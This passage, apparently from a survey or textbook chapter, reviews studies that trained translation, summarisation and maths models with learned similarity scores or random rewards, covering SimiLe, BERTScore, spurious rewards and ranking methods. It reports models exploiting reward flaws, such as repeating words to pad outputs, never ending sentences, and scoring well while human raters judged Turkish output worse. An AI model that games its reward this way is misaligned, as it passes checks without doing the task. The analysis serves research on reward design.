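The encoder learned its vectors from 16.77 million pairs of English paraphrases in ParaNMT, a corpus built by machine-translating the foreign side of bilingual texts into English. Wieting and colleagues kept only pairs that an earlier similarity model scored at 0.5 or more and that shared few three-word sequences. The encoder was therefore trained on sentences with roughly the same meaning but different wording, which BLEU handles badly.

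For a sentence $s$, its paraphrase $s'$ and another sentence $t$ that is not a paraphrase, training minimises

$$\max\left(0,\ \delta - \cos(g(s), g(s')) + \cos(g(s), g(t))\right)$$

The loss is zero when the paraphrase's cosine similarity to $s$ exceeds that of $t$ by at least the margin $\delta$. For example, if the margin were 0.4, a paraphrase at 0.8 and a $t$ at 0.6 would give a loss of 0.2. A random $t$ would usually be so far from $s$ that the loss would be zero and the encoder would learn nothing, so Wieting and colleagues chose the sentence most similar to $s$ from a large pool of training batches.

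On the yearly semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets from 2012 to 2016, SIM's correlation with human ratings ranged from 60.7 to 80.1 (100 is perfect), compared with 37.8 to 67.4 for BLEU. SIM beat the competition winner in four of the five years, without any hand-labelled training data.

On human ratings of machine translation quality, however, SIM's lead over BLEU was smaller, with 58.2 against 53.6 in 2015 and 53.1 against 50.0 in 2016. METEOR scored higher than both. Wieting and colleagues attributed this mostly to fluency, which matters for translation quality but not for similarity of meaning.

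Averaging ignores word order, so SIM can't measure fluency. "The plan rejected the city council" contains the same words as "The city council rejected the plan", so the two sentences have the same vector and a SIM of 1. The reward doesn't teach the policy to write grammatically, so Wieting and colleagues relied on ordinary supervised training for that and kept the supervised loss in the objective, with a weight of 0.2 to 0.4, while they trained on the reward.

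### The length penalty

In their first experiments, Wieting and colleagues used SIM alone, and the model learned to write long sentences, often by repeating words. The averaging also explains this, because an output consisting of the reference written twice has the same average as the reference, so its SIM is 1.

Wieting and colleagues tried turning BLEU's brevity penalty around so that it applied only to outputs longer than the reference, but this favoured short ones. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length:

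$$\mathrm{LP} = e^{\,1 - \frac{\max(|y|,\,|y^*|)}{\min(|y|,\,|y^*|)}}, \qquad \mathrm{SimiLe} = \mathrm{LP}^{0.25} \times \mathrm{SIM}$$

For a reference of 10 tokens and an output of 12, LP is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, and the exponent of 0.25 raises this to 0.95. The two extra words therefore still increase the reward if they raise SIM by a little over 5%. For an output of 20 tokens, such as the reference written twice, LP is 0.37 and the exponent raises it to 0.78, which lowers the reward by 22%. An output of 5 tokens gets the same factor as one of 20.

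The length penalty stops the model from making translations too long by repeating words, but it may encourage repetition in translations of the right length. Suppose a reference has ten different words and the model can translate only six of them. For simplicity, assume that the word vectors have equal magnitude and are at right angles to each other.

| Output | Length | SIM | SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|
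| The six correct words | 6 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| The six correct words, four of them twice | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The six correct words and four wrong ones | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

SIM alone is highest when the model stops after six words, whereas SimiLe is highest when the model fills the remaining space with words already in the translation. Real word vectors are not at right angles, so the numbers would differ in practice, but SimiLe still gives a model that often can't produce the right word an incentive to repeat the ones it can.

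### Higher BLEU without training on BLEU

The translation models were small convolutional networks, each trained on 208,000 to 284,000 sentence pairs, mostly news, while the encoder had been trained mainly on film subtitles. After 200 epochs of supervised training, Wieting and colleagues applied minimum risk training for 10 epochs, with 1 − SimiLe as the loss. For each source sentence they used the 8 best candidates from the model's search and, unlike Shen and colleagues, left out the reference translation.

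They compared this with supervised training alone, with the same procedure using smoothed BLEU, and with an equal mix of BLEU and SimiLe. Each table cell lists BLEU first and SIM second.

| Language | Supervised only | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 / 76.19 | 27.92 / 76.28 | 28.56 / 77.52 | 28.25 / 76.92 |
| Czech | 17.02 / 67.55 | 17.38 / 67.87 | 17.60 / 68.89 | 17.52 / 68.26 |
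| Russian | 17.92 / 69.13 | 17.97 / 69.29 | 18.44 / 70.69 | 18.26 / 70.32 |
| Turkish | 14.47 / 65.97 | 15.10 / 66.53 | 15.47 / 67.76 | 15.40 / 67.14 |

SimiLe gave the best result on both scores in every language. Its lead in SIM is expected because SIM makes up most of the reward. Its lead in BLEU is more interesting, because SimiLe doesn't count word sequences and the caption models trained with encoder rewards had a lower BLEU-4 than the model trained on BLEU. The gains over the BLEU reward are statistically significant but small, from 0.22 points in Czech to 0.64 in German. Wieting and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each evaluation score, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different models.

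The improvement was largest for words that contribute a lot to meaning. Wieting and colleagues compared the systems by F-measure, which here scores how accurately a system produces words of a given type. Averaged over the four languages, rewarding SimiLe instead of BLEU raised the F-measure by 2.50 points on symbols, 1.48 on numbers and 0.63 on nouns, but only 0.03 on determiners such as "the". This is consistent with how the encoder represents sentences, because embeddings trained for averaging tend to give the longest vectors to the words that carry the most meaning, and these dominate the average.

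### Partial credit, measured

Wieting and colleagues attributed their BLEU result to partial credit and to the ties that BLEU produces. To count these ties, they compared the scores of the 8 candidates that the German model produced for each validation sentence before reward training, which gave 28 pairs per sentence and 86,268 in all. SimiLe gave the two candidates different scores in 99.0% of the pairs, and BLEU in 85.1%. The average difference was 4.8 points for SimiLe and 4.3 for BLEU.

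BLEU produces more ties, but it still separates most candidates, partly because of the smoothing. Counting ties also can't show whether a score ranks the candidates correctly, since random scores would almost never tie either.

Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that ties are the main reason. Longer candidate lists improved the models trained with SimiLe more than those trained with BLEU. The researchers had expected longer lists to help BLEU catch up, since a longer list contains more varied scores. SimiLe's larger gain is easier to explain if it ranks candidates better.

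The paper's examples support this. For the reference "All that stuff sure does take a toll", the model trained on BLEU produced "None of this takes a toll", which has a sentence BLEU of 25.98. The SimiLe model produced "All of this is certain to take its toll", which is correct but has a sentence BLEU of only 18.85. SIM scores the correct translation higher, at 77.20 against 54.52. This pair was picked for its contrast, so it doesn't show that the encoder handles negation in general.

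### What the translators thought

For each language, translators rated 200 sentences from 0 to 5 by how well the output conveyed the content of the reference. The sample included only sentences for which the BLEU and SimiLe models gave different outputs.

| Training | German | Czech | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| BLEU reward | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
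| SimiLe reward | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.78 |

The SimiLe model had the highest average rating in German, Czech and Russian. Its lead over the model trained with the BLEU reward was significant in German and Russian and narrowly missed significance in Czech. Its lead over plain supervised training was significant only in Russian. The BLEU reward raised BLEU but slightly lowered the ratings in all three languages, which gives some support to Wieting and colleagues' criticism of BLEU as a training target.

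But most of the averages are close to 1, which on the instruction sheet meant that the topic was the same but the meaning was different. A typical translation from any of these systems was therefore wrong, and the experiment compares bad translations with slightly less bad ones. These ratings don't show whether SimiLe would help a good translation system.

In Turkish, SimiLe fell to 0.78, significantly below both other systems. Wieting and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the SimiLe model repeated itself a lot, which it did not do in the other languages. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, since the same model had the best Turkish BLEU and SIM scores and would have counted as a success without the translators' ratings.

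Wieting and colleagues suspected that SimiLe needs a model that already translates reasonably well, since Turkish had the lowest starting BLEU. They added that the biggest human-rated gains over the BLEU reward came in German and Russian, the languages with the highest starting BLEU. Their averages don't quite support this, because the gain was 0.12 in Czech and only 0.10 in Russian. The idea is still plausible for Turkish, perhaps because a weaker model has more gaps to fill, as the padding example above suggests.

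### A BERT scorer that ignored the ending

Yasui and colleagues also worked on translation in 2019, but with a much larger scorer, a BERT model trained to rate similarity on STS-B, a dataset of 5,700 examples. They first trained the policy, a German-English LSTM, on references. Like Wieting and colleagues, they kept the supervised loss when they added the reward. They sampled outputs with REINFORCE and reduced the noise with a baseline predicted from the policy network's state.

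The data were 30,000 pairs of image captions and 200,000 pairs from the WIT3 corpus. A reward based on GLEU, a BLEU-like metric for single sentences, raised BLEU more than the similarity reward did. Training on something close to the test metric usually has this effect, so Wieting and colleagues' result looks like an exception.

Some outputs never ended. The policy is supposed to produce a special token when the sentence is complete, but Yasui and colleagues explained that BERT could not take this token into account. If the token doesn't affect the score, the policy gains nothing from producing it. SimiLe's length penalty would at least have reduced the reward for very long outputs. Yasui and colleagues reported no human ratings and named them as a next step.

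### Does the content of the reward matter?

An improvement after reinforcement learning may not come from the information in the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-English Transformer on news data until it reached a BLEU score of 30.31. Further training with REINFORCE raised the score to 30.73 when the reward was BLEU, and to 30.72 when every translation received a reward of 1.

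A constant reward should have no effect in expectation, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. But it still changes the probabilities in single updates. Suppose the policy gives "rejected" a probability of 0.80 and "refused" 0.20, every sample earns a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.1. Sampling "rejected" raises its probability to 0.806, and sampling "refused" lowers the probability of "rejected" to 0.773. These changes roughly cancel on average, but the more likely word gains four times out of five. A translation model samples from any particular context only a few times, so in many contexts it never samples the less likely word, and the gain is never corrected.

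Choshen and colleagues call the result the *peakiness effect*, in which probability moves to the words that were already most likely. They measured it as a fall in entropy, which is lower when the distribution is more concentrated. The translation model's average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the BLEU reward. More concentrated distributions can improve BLEU by themselves, and earlier work on language models had achieved similar gains by lowering the sampling temperature.

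They also doubted that the policy could learn much that was new from the reward. In simulations with a noise-free reward, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. When the translation model did not already rank the reference word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) thought that the model in this test had already learned most of what it could from the reward, because Choshen and colleagues had used the same data for supervised training and reinforcement learning. They therefore compared a German-English model already trained on IWSLT14, the dataset they also used for reward training, with one trained on WMT15 data, which had to adapt. They ran each experiment three times, and the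 table gives the average BLEU on the IWSLT14 test set.

| Reward training | Same data as before | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, the BLEU reward raised the score by 2 to 7 points, while the constant reward did not raise it. At the usual learning rate, the constant reward made the model worse during training, so the score of 20.35 is presumably that of the unchanged starting model. With a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward raised BLEU by 0.09 on average.

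This experiment also shows that training can make a model's predictions peakier but less accurate. In the new domain, the constant reward increased the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, compared with 89% for the BLEU reward. But the probability of the reference word fell by 0.12 under the constant reward, while it rose by 0.10 under the BLEU reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer are more convincing where the policy has something left to learn. They don't fully explain the earlier result, because even on familiar data their constant reward gained only 0.01 points, compared with 0.41 for Choshen and colleagues. Small gains on familiar data remain suspect, including those of Wieting and colleagues, who trained with rewards on the same sentence pairs they had used for supervised training and improved on it by 0.5 to 1.0 BLEU.

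Minimum risk training offers some protection because it compares each candidate's cost with the average across candidates, so a constant cost gives no gradient. Choshen and colleagues saw only a small peakiness effect with it in their simulations. The comparison with the BLEU reward also helps, since both models were trained the same way. It is still unclear whether SimiLe outperformed BLEU because it ranks candidates better or because its scores are spread differently and so pushed the model harder in a direction it would have taken anyway.

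### Random rewards for language models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the same question and reported much larger gains. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 points when they rewarded a particular set of wrong answers, and 21.4 points when they assigned rewards by coin toss.

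A large part of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without were right 28.0% of the time. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Models that didn't already have a useful behavior like this, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

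Researchers disagree about why random rewards should strengthen a good habit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards should not make any answer more or less likely on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training may therefore favour what the model already does often. When they removed clipping, runs improved or worsened by chance.

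Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small for the model to learn anything from, and found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that a strong model benefits because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems instead. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards brought at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

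Memorisation can't be the only explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used synthetic arithmetic problems, testing versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training, and still found large gains from random rewards in some of them. At the end of the main training phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random ones by 4.3. Shortly after the model moved to a more selective mix of data, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Across twelve versions from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

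Single runs varied even more. Mao and colleagues trained a model 16 times on stored answers with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, so that run alone would have suggested a much larger gain from random rewards.

These experiments all used problems with a checkable answer, and none used a similarity reward. They don't show that every reward improves every language model. In the long-answer experiments of Li and colleagues, which also used Qwen2.5 models, some rewards raised the grades and others lowered them, so the content of the reward clearly mattered there. But a gain over the starting model is not enough to show that the policy learned anything about meaning from a similarity score.

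### The missing control

*Spurious Rewards* recommends in its conference summary that future studies include a baseline with spurious rewards. A constant is a poor choice of baseline for a similarity reward because it gives no gradient in minimum risk training, self-critical training or GRPO, so the control would only show what happens without the reward.

A better control is to compute the similarity scores and then shuffle them among the candidates for the same input. In the council example, the paraphrase would get 0.90 and the opposite 0.70 half the time, and the scores would be swapped the other half. The scores keep their spread, so the updates are about as large as in the real experiment, but the scores no longer indicate which candidate is better. If the shuffled run improves as much as the real one, the improvement did not come from the encoder.

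Shuffling would not detect a reward that rises for reasons unrelated to meaning. For example, an encoder might give higher scores to outputs typical of news text, whatever they are about. One test is to score each output against the reference for a different input, preferably a reference of similar length so that a length penalty stays comparable. Any gain the policy makes against these mismatched references is unrelated to the meaning of the source sentence.

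Each control needs several runs, because the results of Mao and colleagues varied so much. Each also needs its learning rate tuned separately, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward did harm at one setting and almost nothing at another. The comparison should also use the starting model at its best. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. For a translation model, the equivalent is to tune the temperature or the decoding search, which can give the benefits of a sharper distribution without any reward.

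Neither Wieting and colleagues nor Yasui and colleagues ran any of these controls. The best evidence that SimiLe's content mattered is still its lead over BLEU under the same procedure, but in Turkish the translators preferred the model trained on BLEU.

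## Summaries rewarded by BERTScore (2019)

SimiLe averages a sentence's word vectors into one vector, which loses the word order. BERTScore instead compares every token of the output with every token of the reference, without forming a vector for the whole sentence. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues proposed it in *BERTScore* (2019) for evaluating generated text, and other researchers used it as a reward for summarisation the same year.

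### From matched tokens to a score

BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about money and in one about a river. Let $e^*_i$ be the vectors of the reference tokens and $e_j$ those of the output tokens. BERTScore finds the most similar counterpart of each token in the other text and averages the cosines:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(e^*_i, e_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(e^*_i, e_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

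Recall $R$ falls when the output leaves out something in the reference, and precision $P$ falls when the output adds something. For a shortened version of the council example, take "council rejected plan" as the reference and "council turned down proposal" as the output, with these invented cosines:

| Reference token | council | turned | down | proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| council | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
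| rejected | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| plan | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The largest values in the rows are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85, which average to a recall of 0.83. The largest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, which average to a precision of 0.78. $F_1$ is 0.80. Both "turned" and "down" match "rejected", since two tokens can share a match.

Now suppose the output is "council approved plan", and the cosines between words in the same positions are 0.97, 0.80 and 0.97. $F_1$ is then 0.91, so the wrong report scores higher than the right one. Matching tokens doesn't remove this problem, because one wrong word in a short sentence lowers the score only slightly if its vector is close to that of the right word.

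Raw scores tend to lie in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, $(F_1 - b)/(1 - b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. They intended it only to make the scores easier to read. In self-critical training, the $b$ in the numerator cancels and the advantage grows by a factor of $1/(1-b)$, which is 5 if $b$ is 0.8. This acts like a higher learning rate and gives the reward more weight relative to any supervised loss in the objective.

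### What the token vectors capture

Zhang and colleagues tested how sensitive metrics are to word order, using pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric ranks a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685 and BLEU reached 0.527.

The vectors also contain some information about grammar. On a dataset of shortened texts, BERTScore's precision had a correlation of 0.47 with human grammar ratings, compared with 0.13 for BLEU and 0.16 for ROUGE-L. Recall correlated better with ratings of meaning, at 0.64 compared with 0.36 for precision. The information about grammar matters for training because Wieting and colleagues had to keep a supervised loss when they used SimiLe, which did not measure grammar.

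BERTScore can overrate translations that contain factual errors. Zhang and colleagues compared how human raters and BERTScore ranked 560 translations from German by closeness to the reference. One translation said that a lack of English, instead of German, kept people out of the jobs market. Human raters ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore also underrates some free paraphrases. For "All that stuff sure does take a toll", the reference that SimiLe handled well, human raters ranked the translation "All of this certainly exacts its toll" 90th and BERTScore ranked it 454th. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases because the rankings disagreed, so the cases show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

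### Training on news articles

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) used BERTScore's $F_1$ as the reward in self-critical training. Their policy was a small recurrent network that could also copy words from the article. They first trained it on human summaries from two datasets. Gigaword has 3.8 million training examples, each pairing a short news text with a one-sentence summary. CNN/Daily Mail has 287,000 longer articles with summaries of several sentences.

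The usual reward for this task was ROUGE-L, mixed with the supervised cross-entropy loss because training on ROUGE alone tends to produce repetitive and less readable text. Li and colleagues compared this mixture with BERTScore alone and in combination. The table shows their CNN/Daily Mail results. The last two columns give the share of five-word sequences in the summaries that were repeats and the share that were not in the article.

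| Training | BERTScore $F_1$ | ROUGE-L | Repeated | Not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.77 | 29.46 | – | – |
| ROUGE | 60.11 | 33.89 | – | – |
| ROUGE + supervised loss | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82% | 21.32% |
| BERTScore + ROUGE | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.41% | 34.70% |
| BERTScore + supervised loss | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98% | 31.80% |
| BERTScore | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03% | 41.35% |

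As usual, each reward produced the best result on its own metric. But training on BERTScore alone also raised ROUGE-L from the supervised model's 29.46 to 30.96, while training on ROUGE alone lowered BERTScore from 62.77 to 60.11. The differences were smaller on Gigaword, where the pure BERTScore reward reached 67.06 on BERTScore and 41.73 on ROUGE-L, compared with 66.50 and 42.72 for the ROUGE mixture.

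BERTScore also worked without the supervised loss, which fits its correlation with grammar ratings. A token probably gets a different vector in an ungrammatical sentence than in a grammatical one, so bad grammar can lower the reward.

BERTScore was also fast enough to use as a reward. Zhang and colleagues scored 192.5 sentence pairs per second on a single graphics card of the time. Self-critical training scores two outputs per article, so at that speed, scoring for one pass through CNN/Daily Mail would take about 50 minutes. The actual time would be somewhat longer because the summaries are longer than single sentences. A pass through Gigaword would take about 11 hours.

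### What the judges preferred

Li and colleagues sampled 500 items and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare summaries from the ROUGE mixture and the BERTScore models. The workers saw the article but not the human summary. On CNN/Daily Mail, they judged the pure BERTScore model more fluent in 54.0% of comparisons and less fluent in 31.7%, with ties in the rest. Its lead in relevance to the article was smaller, at 48.7% to 38.5%. On Gigaword, it led 45.4% to 28.8% in fluency and 45.4% to 27.2% in relevance.

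This is better evidence than any automatic score, but the comparison model was weak. Two thirds of the five-word sequences in its CNN/Daily Mail summaries were repeats, so many of the summaries must have been stuck in loops. The researchers who introduced the ROUGE mixture had blocked repetition when generating summaries. Li and colleagues deliberately did not, so that they could measure how much each model repeated itself. That was reasonable, but the judges may mostly have been preferring summaries without loops, which a simple decoding rule could have produced. There was also no human comparison with the purely supervised model, so it is unclear whether readers would see any improvement from reward training.

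The effect on repetition also varied. On Gigaword, where Li and colleagues counted single repeated words, the share was 11.57% with the ROUGE mixture, 7.20% with BERTScore alone, and 20.15% with BERTScore plus the supervised loss. They don't explain why adding the supervised loss nearly tripled the share.

Li and colleagues count new wording as a gain in diversity, and sometimes it clearly is. Changing "sensitive index down on bombay stock exchange" to "sensitive index drops" raised BERTScore from 70.03 to 73.92 and left ROUGE at 45.62. Researchers want a learned reward to give this kind of partial credit. But a sequence that doesn't occur in the article can also be made up. The judges assessed relevance and fluency, not truth, and the reward is poor at detecting a wrong name or date, which is a serious gap for news summaries.

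### "Wins victory" and "euro euro"

One of the failures that Li and colleagues print shows how little BERTScore penalizes clumsy writing. For a headline about the cyclist Rik Verbrugghe, training on BERTScore alone produced "verbrugghe wins victory in tour de romandie prologue stage". Using "wins victory" instead of "takes victory" lowered the headline's BERTScore only from 91.56 to 91.41, but lowered its ROUGE score from 81.79 to 70.10.

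The other headline urged Swedes "to vote yes to euro euro". Repeating "euro" lowered the BERTScore from 96.63 to 95.05, but a correct headline ending in "vote yes to adopting euro" scored only 90.38. A policy choosing between these two would learn to repeat the word.

Jin and Gildea, in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation*, trace such repetition to BERTScore's matching. BLEU limits how often an output can get credit for the same reference word, but BERTScore's precision does not. If the output in the matrix above ended in "proposal proposal" and the vectors stayed the same, the second "proposal" would also match "plan" at 0.85, raising precision from 0.78 to 0.79 and $F_1$ from 0.80 to 0.81. In practice the vectors change with the context, which is presumably why the score for "euro euro" fell slightly instead of rising.

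To fix this, they match tokens one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. Only three output tokens in the example can then be matched, and the repetition lowers $F_1$ from 0.71 to 0.63. But this method also penalizes a paraphrase that uses two words for one, like "turned down" for "rejected".

Jin and Gildea tested this on generating sentences from Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs that show who did what to whom in a sentence. The task should suit a similarity reward because the input specifies the meaning but not the wording. They fine-tuned a T5 language model with 60 million parameters on about 36,000 examples, mixing each reward with the supervised loss.

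| Training | BLEU | METEOR | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 36.37 | 39.94 | 56.30 |
| BLEU reward | 37.06 | 40.30 | 56.08 |
| BERTScore-style reward | 36.06 | 39.85 | 55.45 |
| One-to-one matching | 37.65 | 40.61 | 57.01 |

The BERTScore-style reward did worse than no reward on all of these scores, and one-to-one matching did best on all of them. Zhang and colleagues had found that optimal matching did not consistently improve evaluation. The two findings are compatible because ordinary outputs seldom contain repeated words that inflate the score, so the loophole hardly affects evaluation, but training makes whatever the score overrates more common.

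Jin and Gildea also suspect that BERT's vectors may suit news, which would help explain the success of Li and colleagues, but mislead on other text. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they computed every reward from T5's lowest-level token embeddings, not BERT's. At that level a word probably has the same vector wherever it appears, so a repeated word gets full credit. The poor result is therefore good evidence against greedy matching of such vectors but weaker evidence against BERTScore itself. Jin and Gildea report no human ratings.

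### Credit for single words

Li and colleagues gave every word of a summary the same advantage, although BERTScore is built from token similarities. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, designed a reward that splits into one part per word. With $\phi_s(t)$ for the contextual vector at position $t$ of the output $s$, and $s^*$ for a reference of the same length $T$, it is

$$R(s, s^*) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert \phi_s(t) - \phi_{s^*}(t)\rVert^2\right)$$

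Each term is a kernel, a measure of closeness that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the kernel falls with distance. At the paper's value of 0.06, a squared distance of 10 gives 0.55, and a squared distance of 50 gives 0.05.

Splitting a BLEU reward among individual words is harder, even with the prefix differences that Bahdanau and colleagues used. If the output equals the reference, its precision is already 1 after the first word, so that word gets the whole reward and the correct words after it get none.

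Schmidt and Hofmann wanted to train a model that writes sentences without any input, so every sentence in the training corpus serves as a reference. Comparing each output with 500,000 sentences would be far too slow. They therefore collected the contextual vectors of each word in the corpus and used K-means clustering to reduce them to at most 100 typical ones. A word in the output is compared only with the typical vectors of that same word:

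$$R(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{k}\, \exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert \phi_s(t) - c_k^{w_t}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $c_k^{w_t}$ is the $k$-th typical vector of the word $w_t$. The amount of computation depends on the number of clusters and the length of the output, not on the size of the corpus. The reward now measures whether each word appears in a context like those in which people use it, rather than how close the output is to a particular sentence.

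The vectors do capture context that BLEU misses. Schmidt and Hofmann spliced together halves of unrelated sentences at a shared conjunction, as in "various aircraft safety innovations were proposed and the rooms have their own bathrooms". Their reward was higher for real sentences than for spliced ones, even at words more than ten tokens from the join. With BLEU, the difference was about a tenth as large.

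Credit per word is still less precise than the formula suggests. Replacing a single word noticeably changed the vectors across about seven words. BERT reads in both directions, so the reward at one position also depends on words the policy chooses later. A method that credits a word only with rewards from its own position onwards would miss the word's effect on rewards at earlier positions.

The training results were poor. Used alone, the reward led the model to repeat function words and punctuation, so Schmidt and Hofmann weighted it at 0.25 and BLEU at 0.75. They judged quality by perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The mixture scored 118, close to the 111 of real sentences, while BLEU alone scored 224 and supervised training 944. Despite this near-human score, the model trained on the mixture had collapsed into a few templates such as "vinnie,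 i'm scared." Direct speech made up 40% of the training sentences but 95% of this model's output, and 99% of the output of the model trained with BLEU alone.

### Differentiating through BERT

A policy gradient treats the reward as a plain number because a choice between whole words has no derivative. Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021), in *BERTTune*, avoided the choice. Instead of picking a word, their translation model passes BERT the average of all word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities:

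$$\bar{e}_t = \sum_i p_t^i\, e^i$$

If "rejected" has a probability of 0.8 and "approved" 0.2, BERT receives a vector four fifths of the way from "approved" to "rejected". A small change in the probabilities moves this vector slightly, so the gradient of BERTScore can flow back through the frozen BERT into the translation model. BERT and the translation model must share a vocabulary.

Such a blend corresponds to no word, and BERT was not trained on such blends. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues therefore also tried versions that concentrate the weights. The most successful, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise and sharpens the probabilities. Their setting sharpens so strongly that, without the noise, odds of four to one would become about a million to one, so BERT receives something very close to a real word.

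This method also keeps exposure bias, which reinforcement learning can reduce, because the model still trains on the preceding words of the reference.

The gains were small. With Gumbel-Softmax, German-English BLEU rose from 33.61 to 33.97 and BERTScore from 77.56 to 78.32, averaged over three runs. English-Turkish BLEU rose from 17.68 to 18.26, and the improvements on English-Spanish were slight.

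The gains in BERTScore also didn't last. On the German-English validation set, BERTScore peaked early in the second epoch and was back at its starting level in the fourth, while BLEU fell as BERTScore rose. On the test set, only the Gumbel-Softmax version beat the baseline in BLEU. The other two versions scored 33.58 and 33.39, slightly below the baseline. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues nonetheless write that all their models beat the baseline in BLEU on the test set and that the trade-off disappeared there.

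Jin and Gildea cite this overfitting as evidence of domain mismatch, but it doesn't fit that explanation very well. If BERT scored the text wrongly, BERTScore should have kept rising while the translations got worse. Instead, BERTScore fell on new sentences, which looks more like the model memorizing its training data. Training for only a few epochs and using a validation set is enough to deal with memorization, but a validation set scored by BERTScore can't show where BERTScore is wrong.

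### What later summarisation work made of it

Summarisation researchers did not adopt BERTScore as the standard reward. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) inferred from Li and colleagues' results that a BERTScore reward may not improve ROUGE on the test set, and concluded that the reward should match the evaluation metric. They trained PEGASUS, a large pretrained summariser, with ROUGE-L as the reward. With all the training data, the best ROUGE-L score rose from 37.94 to 38.28 on CNN/Daily Mail and from 33.31 to 34.67 on XSum, a set of BBC articles.

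Their advice makes sense for raising ROUGE but not for deciding whether ROUGE is the right target. Judges in the earlier study preferred the summaries with the lower ROUGE-L. Parnell and colleagues themselves noted in closing that a ROUGE reward doesn't easily improve performance, and they named BERTScore as something to try next.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, dropped reinforcement learning, which they considered less stable and more sensitive to design choices. They had a pretrained model write several candidate summaries for each article, sorted these from best to worst with a metric, and trained the model to give better candidates higher probability:

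$$\sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\left(0,\ f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\right)$$

$f(S)$ is the length-adjusted log-probability of a candidate $S$. The loss is zero when each candidate's $f(S)$ exceeds that of every lower-ranked candidate by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks. Combining this loss with the supervised loss raised ROUGE-L on CNN/Daily Mail from 41.09 to 44.57, a far larger gain than Parnell and colleagues had achieved. The main experiments ranked candidates by ROUGE, but Liu and colleagues also report improvements from ranking them by BERTScore.

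Ranking probably also makes a metric harder to exploit. The candidates come from a model that was not trained on the metric, so few of them will contain the strange text that a policy learns to produce when trained to maximize reward. *BRIO* doesn't test this directly.

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) keeps the ranking but trains on different scores, which are model-based and measure completeness and conciseness. It uses the ratio between them to steer a summary towards one or the other. These scores resemble BERTScore's recall and precision, which Li and colleagues had merged into a single number.

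## X-ray reports rewarded by a medical encoder

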